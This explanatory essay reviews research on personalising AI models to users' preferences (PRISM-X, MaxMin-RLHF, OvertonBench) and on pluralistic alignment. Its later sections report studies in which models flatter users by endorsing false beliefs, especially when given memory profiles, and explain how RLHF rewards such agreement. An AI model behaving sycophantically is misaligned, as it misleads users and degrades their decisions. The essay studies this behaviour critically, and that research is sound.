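A study with 14 people compared three ways for a new user to set the strength. The first was a slider, which needed no data. The second was a calibration step that showed pairs of answers and narrowed in on a setting over two or three rounds. The third started at zero and adjusted itself when the user sounded dissatisfied. People's first slider setting and the result of calibration each pointed the same way as the preference they had reported beforehand in 86% of cases, compared with 57% for the setting the third method had reached by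 the end of the chat. The slider fell short of 100% perhaps because people had changed their minds since reporting their preferences or read the scale differently.

On average, people rated the slider about the same as an ordinary chatbot, and found only calibration significantly more satisfying. Six people liked the slider best, five preferred the version that learned from the chat, and three preferred calibration. So people may differ in how they want to personalise an assistant as well as in what they want from it.

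Other methods compute a direction from a person's history. *SteerX* (2025) describes methods that use past queries paired with authentic responses from that user, which new users don't have. *FleetPilot* (2026) computes a new direction for each question and keeps relevant text from the user's history in the prompt. It also warns that comparing two sets of texts may not isolate the preference, and that applying a direction more strongly may not always increase the trait. The first problem probably affects length, because long and short answers usually differ in detail and formality too. A "shorter" direction might therefore also make answers blunter.

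### PRISM-X: a test with the people who supplied the data

The evidence so far comes mostly from simulated users or from judgments by language models. *PRISM-X* is a much better test, because it asked the people who had supplied the training data. The original PRISM participants had produced 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models. About two years later, 530 of them, in 52 countries, returned to try four assistants without being told which was which:

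- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on all the PRISM comparisons, with no record of who made them.
- The personalised model was the same model after P-DPO, with each participant's own embedding.
- The profile model had no extra training. Its prompt contained either the participant's demographic details or those details plus a summary by GPT-4o of their stated preferences and past conversations. Some participants got the 8B model and others a 70B one.

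Each participant held four rounds of conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one on a controversial topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw answers from four assistants side by side and chose the best. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

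| | Personalised | Pooled | Base | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen first after one answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating compared with base | +5.78 | +4.33 | – | −3.61 |
| Weekly price compared with base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |
| Average first answer, in characters | 355 | 355 | 306 | 262 |

The advantage of the tuned models held across all four subjects, including wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered.

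The profiles did badly, but the type of profile mattered. Assistants with a GPT-4o summary had an average rating of 59, about the same as the base model, while those with only demographic details averaged 52. The researchers considered the differences between the profile conditions minimal and mostly reported the conditions together. Age, gender and employment status are weak evidence of what kind of answers someone likes. The researchers caution that their prompts were not optimised and that prompting probably works better with stronger models. None of the profiles consisted only of the participant's own instructions, like those a ChatGPT user writes in the settings.

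### Most of the gain came from pooled feedback

The personalised model beat the base model by 5.78 points. Pooled tuning accounted for 4.33 of those points, or three-quarters of the gain, and individual embeddings added the other 1.46. The difference between the two tuned models was statistically significant in the ratings, borderline in the first choices and not significant in the rankings. When people chose one of the two tuned models first, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time.

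This weakens the case for adaptation as a first step. A developer who had only the PRISM data and an 8B model would have got most of the benefit by changing the weights for everyone. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of the original PRISM ratings also found that a better model of everyone's ratings improved predictions far more than personal information did. *PRISM-X* found no sign that training on people with conflicting preferences had made the model worse for the average participant.

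The study's design limits what this result shows. There was little data for learning the embeddings, since PRISM collected fewer than 50 ratings per person on average. The pooled model was also trained on data from the same people who later judged it. If they returned to similar topics, the model could have learned their preferences from the kinds of question they asked, without any record of their identity. A company that tuned a model on 1,500 people and released it to millions would lose that advantage.

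An average also does not show who gained. A gap of 1.46 points might mean that everyone was slightly happier, or that one person in ten gained 14.6 points and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, personalisation would be well worth having for those who gained. Results for users whose tastes differ most from the majority's would help to distinguish the two cases.

### How much of it was length

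The tuned models' first answers were 49 characters (about eight words) longer than the base model's. Over whole conversations, the tuned models wrote 297 more characters than the two untuned models.

Each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of its being the participant's first choice. If the relationship were causal, 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The measured advantages over the base model were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one, so length could explain most of the first and more than half of the second. This calculation is rough, but the researchers' own adjustment for length gave similar results. The pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, while the personalised model kept a significant advantage in first choices, rankings and ratings.

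The two tuned models wrote first answers of the same average length, so the personalised model can't owe its small lead to longer answers overall. It may have written more for people who like detail and less for people who don't, which would produce the same average. It may also have learned something unrelated to length. The strongest predictor of high ratings among the traits the researchers measured was specificity, meaning concrete content instead of platitudes, and tuning had increased it. (Tuning had increased sycophancy as well, which participants also rewarded.)

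These results are weak evidence about the 250-word default in the running example. The models in the original PRISM study had instructions to stay under 50 words, and first answers in *PRISM-X* averaged roughly 45 to 60 words. People who prefer 60 words to 50 may still find 600 too many. When answers are this short, making all of them longer could easily please most people, which leaves less for personalisation to improve. A fair test of adaptation to length would use answers ranging from 50 to 900 words and include people who had asked for answers near each end of that range.

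### What people said about being personalised for

The returning participants saw the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, so the agreement wasn't due to a lack of new experience. But people easily agree with their own broad statements, and 47% chose to edit theirs, though mostly in small ways. Someone can prefer concise answers for years and still want a 400-word answer to a particular question about dough.

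Participants also preferred being asked about their preferences to having them inferred. They rated each method's acceptability on a 0–100 scale that combined usefulness, comfort and a sense of control. Active methods, such as rating answers or stating preferences, averaged 74.2, while passive methods, such as inferring preferences from demographics or psychological traits, averaged 52.5. Learning from chat history was in between. People thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control. By this measure, users would find a custom instruction about length more acceptable than a memory feature that infers the same preference without asking.

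### Simulated users and real ones

*PRISM-X* repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant based on their profile. The simulation closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four assistants, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but was much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite assistant 40% of the time when shown their real conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations in their place. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

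Simulated users were also strongly biased towards the assistant listed first. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first assistant best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the assistant in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time.

This kind of error matters more for personalisation than for most research. If a simulator gets the average right but individuals wrong, a developer can still use it to find out which default is more popular, but not to check whether the model gave each person the answer that was right for them.

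P-DPO did better with simulated users than with real ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants and compare personalised models with ordinary DPO, and the personalised models won between 62% and 66% of the time. Real participants in *PRISM-X* preferred the personalised model to the pooled one by only 53% to 47%. Simulation may explain only part of the difference, because the two tests used different starting models, and the first had just 76 comparisons and counted ties as wins for both sides. The POPI and VPL results need similar caution, because they show that a method can recover a preference that researchers built into a simulated user, which is easier than finding out what a person wants.

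### The argument for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that every way of combining conflicting preferences favours someone, so a single reward signal is never neutral. It serves an average user who may not exist, and it disadvantages users more when their tastes are in the minority on several features at once.

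A default can match the majority's preference on every feature and still be wrong in some respect for most users. Suppose 70% of users share the majority preference on each of length, tone and formatting, and the three preferences are unrelated. A default that follows the majority on all three then fully suits only 0.7³, or about 34%, of users.

Gârbacea concludes that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps some people and makes nobody worse off. But in *PRISM-X*, personalising by profile left people less satisfied on average than giving everyone the base model. Gârbacea's claim may hold for personalisation that works well, but a developer can't assume it holds for a given method. An assistant that misjudges someone gives them a worse answer than a good default would have.

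The paper answers six objections, and *PRISM-X* bears on most of them. To the objection that current assistants are good enough, Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen what a personalised assistant could do for them. *PRISM-X* participants compared one with a pooled model and only slightly preferred it, which favours the objection, at least for short answers from a small model with little data on each person. The same result gives some support to a second objection, that general improvements should come first. Gârbacea answers that adapting to the person itself improves performance for many uses, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. However, those scores don't show how much users notice the improvement.

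The evidence supports Gârbacea on computation. The personalised model needed only ten soft tokens per user, while the written profiles averaged 175 or 581 tokens. The objection about data is harder to answer. The paper suggests learning from a few well-chosen examples, as VPL tries to do, but this has yet to show a large benefit with real people.

Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn by arguing that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others properly depend on the situation, and that a good system would treat the two kinds differently. The 92% who stood by their old statements support the claim that some preferences are stable. But current models often apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong, so treating the two kinds differently is still mostly a goal.

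The remaining two objections are that personalised models would have no shared standards and that detailed profiles would make manipulation easier. Gârbacea answers the first with "bounded personalization", in which safety and accuracy stay the same for everyone, and the second by arguing that imposing the majority's tastes on everyone is also a form of manipulation. The second answer is the weakest of the six replies, because a 250-word default may annoy someone who wants 100 words but doesn't exploit anything the assistant has learned about them.

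Gârbacea's limits on personalisation depend on whom a behaviour affects. Length, tone and format mainly affect the person who asked, so the paper considers them clearly appropriate to personalise. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for all users. On value-laden topics, the paper would allow personalisation only with transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns. Two people can get longer or shorter explanations of bread dough without disagreeing about anything, but if they get different answers about abortion or immigration because the assistant has learned their politics, they may come away with different ideas of what the dispute is about.

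## Pluralistic alignment applied to disagreement between users

An assistant that gives everyone the same account of a moral or political dispute still needs a rule for what goes into it. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and preferences differ, without assuming one correct answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms:

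- *Overton pluralism*: one answer covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the answer faithfully reflects a view, value or group that someone has specified.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The table uses invented numbers to show how each form of pluralistic alignment applies to the bread-dough question and to a moral one.

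| | Half of users want 100 words about dough, half want 400 | 60% of people support the death penalty, 40% oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A complete 100-word answer, then 300 words of detail | The main positions, with reasons for each |
| Steerable | 100 words for a user who asks for a short answer | The Catholic case against it, for a user who asks for that |
| Distributional | 100 or 400 words, at random | Support in 60% of conversations, opposition in 40% |

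Applied to length, steerable pluralism just means giving users the length they ask for. Overton pluralism suits opinions better than lengths, because an essay can argue both for and against the death penalty, but an answer can't be both 100 and 400 words long. Putting a short answer before the details partly serves both preferences, since a reader in a hurry can stop there.

Covering every view also takes space. The questions in one US survey, described below, had seven to ten distinct views on average, so a 100-word answer would have 10 to 14 words for each. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment to quality control and to longer answers that each combine the content of several base model answers. If so, a developer who halves the default answer length may also remove some of the views.

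### Random answers suit a survey better than a person

With random lengths, half of the dough answers miss by 300 words, so the average squared error is 0.5 × 300² = 45,000, twice the 22,500 from a fixed default of 250 words. The same doubling occurs whenever the model draws its length from the same distribution as the lengths users want, but independently of who is asking. The average squared error is then the variance of the lengths users want plus the variance of the answer lengths, and the two variances are equal.

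Random lengths and a fixed default both have an average absolute error of 150 words, but a fixed default is more predictable for someone who asks several questions.

A researcher piloting a survey might ask the model a question 1,000 times to estimate how a population would answer. She needs the proportions to be right, and a model that always says "250 words" would wrongly suggest that nobody wants 100 or 400. But a person who asks about the death penalty sees only one answer, so if the model sampled from a distribution of views, one user could get a case for execution and another a case against it by chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating or studying populations, and note that its randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Stance-distribution matching and Spectrum Tuning, described earlier, both bring models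 closer to a target distribution.

Even for simulation, matching the whole population's overall split isn't enough, because a model can do that and still get each group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, where one chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall 50–50 split right.

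### Dividing influence on a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones. If the base model writes both equally often, standard RLHF at β = 10 trains it to write long answers 98% of the time. Two newer methods produce short answers more often.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the assistant for whichever group is currently worst off. Their method needs a record of which rater made each comparison, though not of which group the rater belongs to:

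1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own raters, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Train the assistant in small steps. Before each one, find the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and adjust the weights to raise that score, subject to the KL penalty.

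Step 4 does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If each group values its preferred length at 1 and the other length at 0, and we ignore the KL penalty, training helps whichever group is worse off until each gets its preferred length half the time, even if the groups are split 99–1.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose *population-proportional alignment*, which aims to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who like it best. It works on pooled comparisons with no record of who made them. For each answer, the method finds *u*, the share of raters who chose that answer in its worst match against any single rival. People who like an answer best choose it over every rival, so their share of the population can't exceed *u*. The method then sets

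probability of an answer = its *u* / sum of *u* over all answers

With two answers, *u* is 0.6 for long and 0.4 for short, so the assistant writes long answers 60% of the time.

| Method | Long-answer users who get their length | Short-answer users who get theirs | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 10 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Population-proportional | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| MaxMin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
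| Following a 90% accurate signal of each user's wish | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Among 1,000 users, if MaxMin replaces standard RLHF, about 193 more people who want short answers get the right length, but 290 fewer people who want long ones do. That may be fair, but it's a poor choice if the assistant can find out what each person wants.

MaxMin looks better when a compromise exists. If the assistant can write any length and loss is measured as squared error, a default of 280 words gives the lowest average loss, 21,600, with 14,400 for the majority and 32,400 for the minority. The MaxMin default is 250 words, which gives both groups a loss of 22,500 and so raises the average by only 900.

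MaxMin looks better still when the groups' wishes are compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated raters of film reviews, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% short ones. Standard RLHF made GPT-2's reviews positive but not short, while MaxMin made them both. In a larger test, they used GPT-4 to simulate three pairs of groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, answers from standard RLHF beat the original model's in about 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes. MaxMin raised that to between 56% and 60%, with little change for the majority. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly seven points. The clustering worked perfectly after four rounds, but the test used equal numbers of raters from two groups, so it doesn't show that the clustering can find a small minority.

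A more basic difficulty with MaxMin is that it compares scores across groups. A group's comparisons between answers determine only the gaps between its own scores. Adding five points to every score in a group's reward model would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but that group would then seldom count as worst off and would have little influence on training. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, which affects which groups training helps.

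Population-proportional alignment avoids comparing scores but loses information in another way. With the five raters from the earlier voting example, the assistant writes each answer exactly as often as raters rank it first: short 60% of the time, medium 40% and long never. Now suppose 60% of raters rank the answers long, medium, short, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Then *u* is 0.6 for long and 0.4 each for medium and short, which adds up to 1.4. The assistant writes long answers 43% of the time and medium and short ones 29% each, although no rater ranks medium first.

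The method can't rule out that medium is somebody's favourite. The pooled comparisons would be the same if 40% of users ranked the answers medium, short, long; another 40% ranked them long, short, medium; and the remaining 20% ranked them long, medium, short. Medium would then be the favourite of 40%, and short would be nobody's favourite. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can tell the two populations apart.

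Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with 40% of the population can never raise its favourite's share above 70% this way, and it gains nothing when there are only two answers. An adjustable setting moves the method from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the proportional version beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons and gave every film at least 49% of its fair share of recommendations. At the majority end of the setting, the method won 78% of comparisons but at least one film got none of its fair share, the same results as RLHF without a KL limit. The trade-off was much smaller for a three-billion-parameter language model trained on simulated preferences about style. The proportional version won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model and gave every group at least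 50% of its share, while DPO won 84.8% and gave the least-served group 38%.

*Modular Pluralism*, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the work between models instead. A main model uses comments from several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. It can summarise all the comments (Overton), use the one that fits a requested view (steerable), or combine the smaller models' predicted answers in chosen proportions (distributional). Developers can add a community without retraining the main model. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no weighting can recover a view that is missing from all the smaller models.

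### How plural current models are

Wu and Bodhwani's survey sorts research by the form of pluralism it pursues and the people it uses as a reference. Of the 38 entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only four Overton, although Overton arguably matters most to someone asking an assistant about a contested issue.

The most detailed test of Overton pluralism is OvertonBench, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions about politics and values. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the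 group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

On average, an answer covered 39% of the views. DeepSeek V3 did best with 42%, and Gemma 3-27B did worst with 35%. A model that covered exactly one view per question would score 17%. The answers from all eight models combined covered only 69% of the views.

A second score, which weights each view by how many people hold it, averaged 48%. A hypothetical model that fully represented only the largest group on each question would score 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. An answer can mention many positions and still leave most readers feeling unrepresented. On the death penalty, for example, participants fell into nine groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered six of them, but those six contained only 46% of participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, which contained 3%.

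That last figure also shows that the unweighted score can depend on very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, so 3% is two people, and each of those two views apparently belonged to one person. Another question had 19 groups, or about three people per group. I would therefore put more weight on the weighted score. The models also date from early 2025 or before. An automated version of the benchmark makes it easier to test newer ones, and its rankings of models correlated at 0.88 with those from people.

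Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with a separate measure of political slant. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. But coverage and neutrality differ in principle, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

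*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the separate claims people made in real discussions. The models covered fewer of these claims when the user revealed a belief. Adapting to a user in this way works against Overton pluralism, but shortening an answer to suit the user need not, if it keeps the main positions.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to move towards the right target. If a group splits 70–30 on a question and the model's default is 50–50, the default is 20 points off. A model that always gives the majority answer when told to speak for that group has moved in the right direction, but it is now 30 points off. It stereotypes the group by presenting the majority view as unanimous.

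*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes the target as a set of attribute scores between 0 and 1 instead of using group labels. Its method, few-shot comparative regression, has a model score candidate answers on attributes such as verbosity, using a few examples, then picks the answer closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.2 for verbosity and 0.8 for helpfulness. An answer that scores 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.14 away by straight-line distance, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.61 away, so the method picks the first. The model needs to score the answers only once, even if users have different targets. The method only selects answers, so someone still has to provide good candidates.

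Raters disagree about toxicity as well as style and opinion. Ali and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers trained models on such ratings, keeping the raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. Keeping these disagreements can therefore be useful even if the developer wants a single default for everyone.

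### Who decides what gets a share

All of these methods require someone to choose whose views count. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population for a general assistant like ChatGPT would be. A developer might choose its current users, the adults of one country or everyone alive, and each choice would imply different proportions. The proportions also depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If a system gives three views equal weight, each gets a third. If the developer then splits one of them into two near-identical views, each of the four gets a quarter, so that side's share rises to half without anyone changing their mind.

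Some methods reduce this discretion. Population-proportional alignment works without groups, OvertonBench derives them from participants' votes, and MaxMin gives the same result if a group is split into two with identical preferences. But someone still recruits the raters and writes the candidate answers. Wu and Bodhwani note that people can't choose a view that no candidate answer expresses, so a diverse panel can still produce a narrow set of opinions.

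In 2025 OpenAI sought public input on its Model Spec through an exercise it calls *collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to value-laden prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised it in response to some of the disagreements. This is a reasonable way to improve a shared default, and it provides better evidence than complaints from people who choose to write in. But it doesn't give a different answer to people who disagree with the revised default, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

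Critics may also worry that pluralism gives extreme views some influence. The amount depends on the form of pluralism. If 2% of people hold a hateful view, a distributional model expresses it in 2% of its answers, and MaxMin gives that 2% as much influence as everyone else combined. An Overton answer includes the view only if it counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest applying a similar filter to distributional models, so that the answers represent only the other 98%. The filter can require a minimum level of support or exclude some content outright, but someone must set the limit in either case. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a fringe position seems as well supported as a common one. An assistant can reduce this by stating how much support or evidence each view has, if it has accurate information about that.

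I think a developer can offer some real pluralism even if it controls the filter, the panel and the sharing rule, because an answer that sets out four positions is more plural than one that sets out a single position, whoever wrote the rule. The developer's incentives are still a problem, because a company may not want to serve all its users equally well, and better training methods don't change that.

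### Competition between developers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* whether competition could solve that problem. In their mathematical model, several companies each decide how their assistant will converse. Each user then picks the assistant that helps them most, talks to it and makes a decision. The companies care what users decide. For example, a drug manufacturer might offer doctors an assistant and want them to prescribe its products.

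The main result assumes that each company's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's decision. It also assumes that each user's interests match some weighted combination of the companies' interests in that user's decision, with no negative weights. For example, if one company's assistant gives cost too much importance and another's gives it too little, a combination of the two may match what the user wants, but no combination will if every company overstates the importance of cost. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) made a similar assumption for a market with a single user.

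Under these assumptions, if companies can treat each user differently, then in every Nash equilibrium (where no company can gain by changing only its own policy), every user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that has only the information all the companies share. Suppose one user did worse. Any company could offer that user such an assistant without affecting anyone else, and the user would switch. Because no company can gain from this change in equilibrium, the switch can't raise any company's payoff from this user's decision. But the user's interests are a weighted combination of those payoffs, so the switch can't benefit the user either, which contradicts the assumption that the user was doing worse.

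The argument fails if each company must offer everyone the same assistant. Suppose Ann and Ben can each pick one of 20 options, only one of which is right. The right option is worth 1 to them, a wrong one 0, and not choosing 0.1, so a blind guess, worth 0.05 on average, isn't worth making. Two companies know the right option. The first gains 1 point if Ann picks correctly and 2 points if Ben doesn't choose, and the second has the same interests with the names reversed. If both assistants stay silent, each company gets 2 points. A company that revealed the answer would reveal it to both users and get only 1, so both stay silent and Ann and Ben get 0.1 each. With personalisation, the first company tells Ann and the second tells Ben. Both users get 1, and each company gets only 1 point because it can't stop the other from telling the user it wanted kept uninformed.

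This argument for adaptation doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, but Collina and colleagues do assume that companies commit to a policy in advance and that users respond to it perfectly. The guarantee covers only information that all the relevant companies have, so it offers little assurance about a company with a large lead. Personalisation also isn't always necessary. A common assistant can serve everyone well if each relevant company's payoff is a weighted sum of users' own interests and its assistant can reveal everything it has learned.

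The researchers used US opinion surveys to test how realistic their assumptions about interests are, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Combinations of models matched a group's answers better than any single model, and adding models improved the match, though some groups remained harder to match than others. The condition for a common assistant was harder to meet, with errors about 30% to 40% larger. The test measured average errors, but the theorems require a limit on the worst-case error. The language models in the test also weren't competing for users.

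The model's weakest assumption seems to me to be that people try out the assistants and choose the one that leads them to the best decisions. ChatGPT users sometimes gave a thumbs-up to agreeable answers that served them badly. If people chose assistants the same way, the market would reward the company whose assistant flatters each user best.

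## When an assistant should not adapt to the user

The argument for adaptation depends on the assumption that giving people what they ask for is good for them and for others. This is usually true of *form* (length, tone and layout) but less reliably true of *content* (factual claims and verdicts).

Suppose a user believes that salt makes bread dough rise faster, when in fact it slows the yeast. An assistant can correct this in ten words or 300, gently or bluntly, and make the same claim each time. Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style should vary between users. A developer can check whether an assistant meets this standard by asking it the same questions under different style settings and comparing the claims in its answers.

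Readers seem to respond separately to an assistant's tone and to whether it endorses their behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI's reply. The reply either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, and its tone was either warm and human-like or neutral. Endorsement raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale, while tone had no significant effect on that belief.

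Tone and factual content are harder to keep separate in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth also became more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making answers warmer required all factual details to stay the same.

### A short answer without the warning

Length is harder to separate from content than tone is, because a short enough answer has to leave claims out. A reader told to let dough rest will still do so if the answer omits the explanation of gluten, but other omissions change what the reader should do. For example, a user who likes short answers might ask whether they can take paracetamol with a cold remedy. "Yes" is right for some remedies, but others already contain paracetamol, and too much can cause serious liver damage.

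As a fixed rule, the assistant should keep any warning that could plausibly prevent serious harm, and apply the request for brevity to everything else. The warning can still be short, as in this 14-word answer: "Only if the remedy contains no paracetamol, because too much can damage your liver."

The best objection is that people who ask for short answers often want to get rid of warnings in particular. Someone who sees a warning in every answer may also learn to skip them all. The rule therefore needs a threshold for when to include a warning. At 240 words a minute, a 15-word warning takes about four seconds to read, so a thousand readers spend roughly an hour on it in total. Preventing one overdose is worth that hour, but preventing a dense loaf of bread is not. The threshold can also depend on what the user has said, since a nurse who explains that she has checked the ingredients doesn't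 need to be told to check them.

Omissions can matter even when nobody is in danger. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who likes concise writing but needs a team report that has detailed requirements. The report should still meet those requirements.

### Agreement with a false belief

Accuracy should also stay the same for every user. An assistant should correct a user who is wrong about salt, at whatever length and in whatever tone suits them. But having information about a user may lead an assistant to agree with them even if they never asked for agreement.

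Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

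| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile contained less information than the history but had a much larger effect on three models. One likely reason is that the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the effect of chat history had nothing to do with the user, since adding unrelated synthetic conversations raised Gemini's rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15. GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable when given a profile.

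By contrast, chat history alone didn't bring political explanations significantly closer to the students' views. They moved a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred those views.

Memory can also keep a mistake but drop the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or an everyday moral dilemma. A model later answered a related question, using either the full conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right with no context.

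For GPT-5.2, the rate on moral questions was 5.7% with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, one of the three memory systems tested. On science and medicine, it never exceeded 4%. The moral dilemmas had widely accepted answers, but a model might reasonably treat a note about someone's moral views as a request to apply them, so the 41.2% is weaker evidence of factual sycophancy than it appears.

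Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens for each moral conversation. They kept the user's claim but tended to lose the assistant's objection, so the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. Including the assistant's side in the notes, or summarising the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy. The same compression could distort preferences about length, for example by turning "keep it short, I'm on my phone" into "prefers short answers".

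Other models are less resistant on factual questions. Xiang and colleagues placed a user's familiar but incorrect memory, such as being taught in school that the Great Wall is visible from space, directly before an objective question. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as one form of *over-personalisation*. The other forms are bringing up irrelevant personal details and giving much the same answer to different questions. The benchmark has 1,700 test items based on the long-term conversations of 20 people. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because an assistant with no memory can't mention irrelevant memories, so comparing memory systems is more informative.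 With GPT-4o mini, the memory system MEMOS recalled facts about users correctly 78% of the time, compared with 49% for simple text retrieval. But MEMOS was worse at avoiding over-personalisation, scoring 42 out of 100 to text retrieval's 56. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often reduced useful personalisation.

The strongest argument against a fixed rule is that users are sometimes right when the model is wrong. When Bensal and colleagues' simulated users held correct beliefs, the stored notes corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers to moral questions. But GPT-5.2 got only about 5 in 100 questions wrong without notes, while Mem0's notes of mistaken beliefs turned about 39 in 100 answers from right to wrong. At those rates, users would have to be right roughly nine times in ten for the notes to do more good than harm. The assistant should treat a user's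 belief as a reason to check its answer, and change the answer only if the evidence supports the change.

Tolety and colleagues also ask whether agreement is sycophantic when a question has no settled answer. It need not be, since an assistant can properly give two people different advice about whether to take a secure job or a risky one if they want different things. But it would be sycophantic to tell each of them that the evidence favours whatever they had already chosen.

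### How training rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how human feedback can make a model more agreeable. They start from the formula in which training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(β × reward). For a question that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Training makes agreement more common exactly when

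average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers > the same average over correcting answers

Whether weak training makes an assistant agree with users more often depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. Strong training can increase agreement even if only a few agreeing answers have very high rewards.

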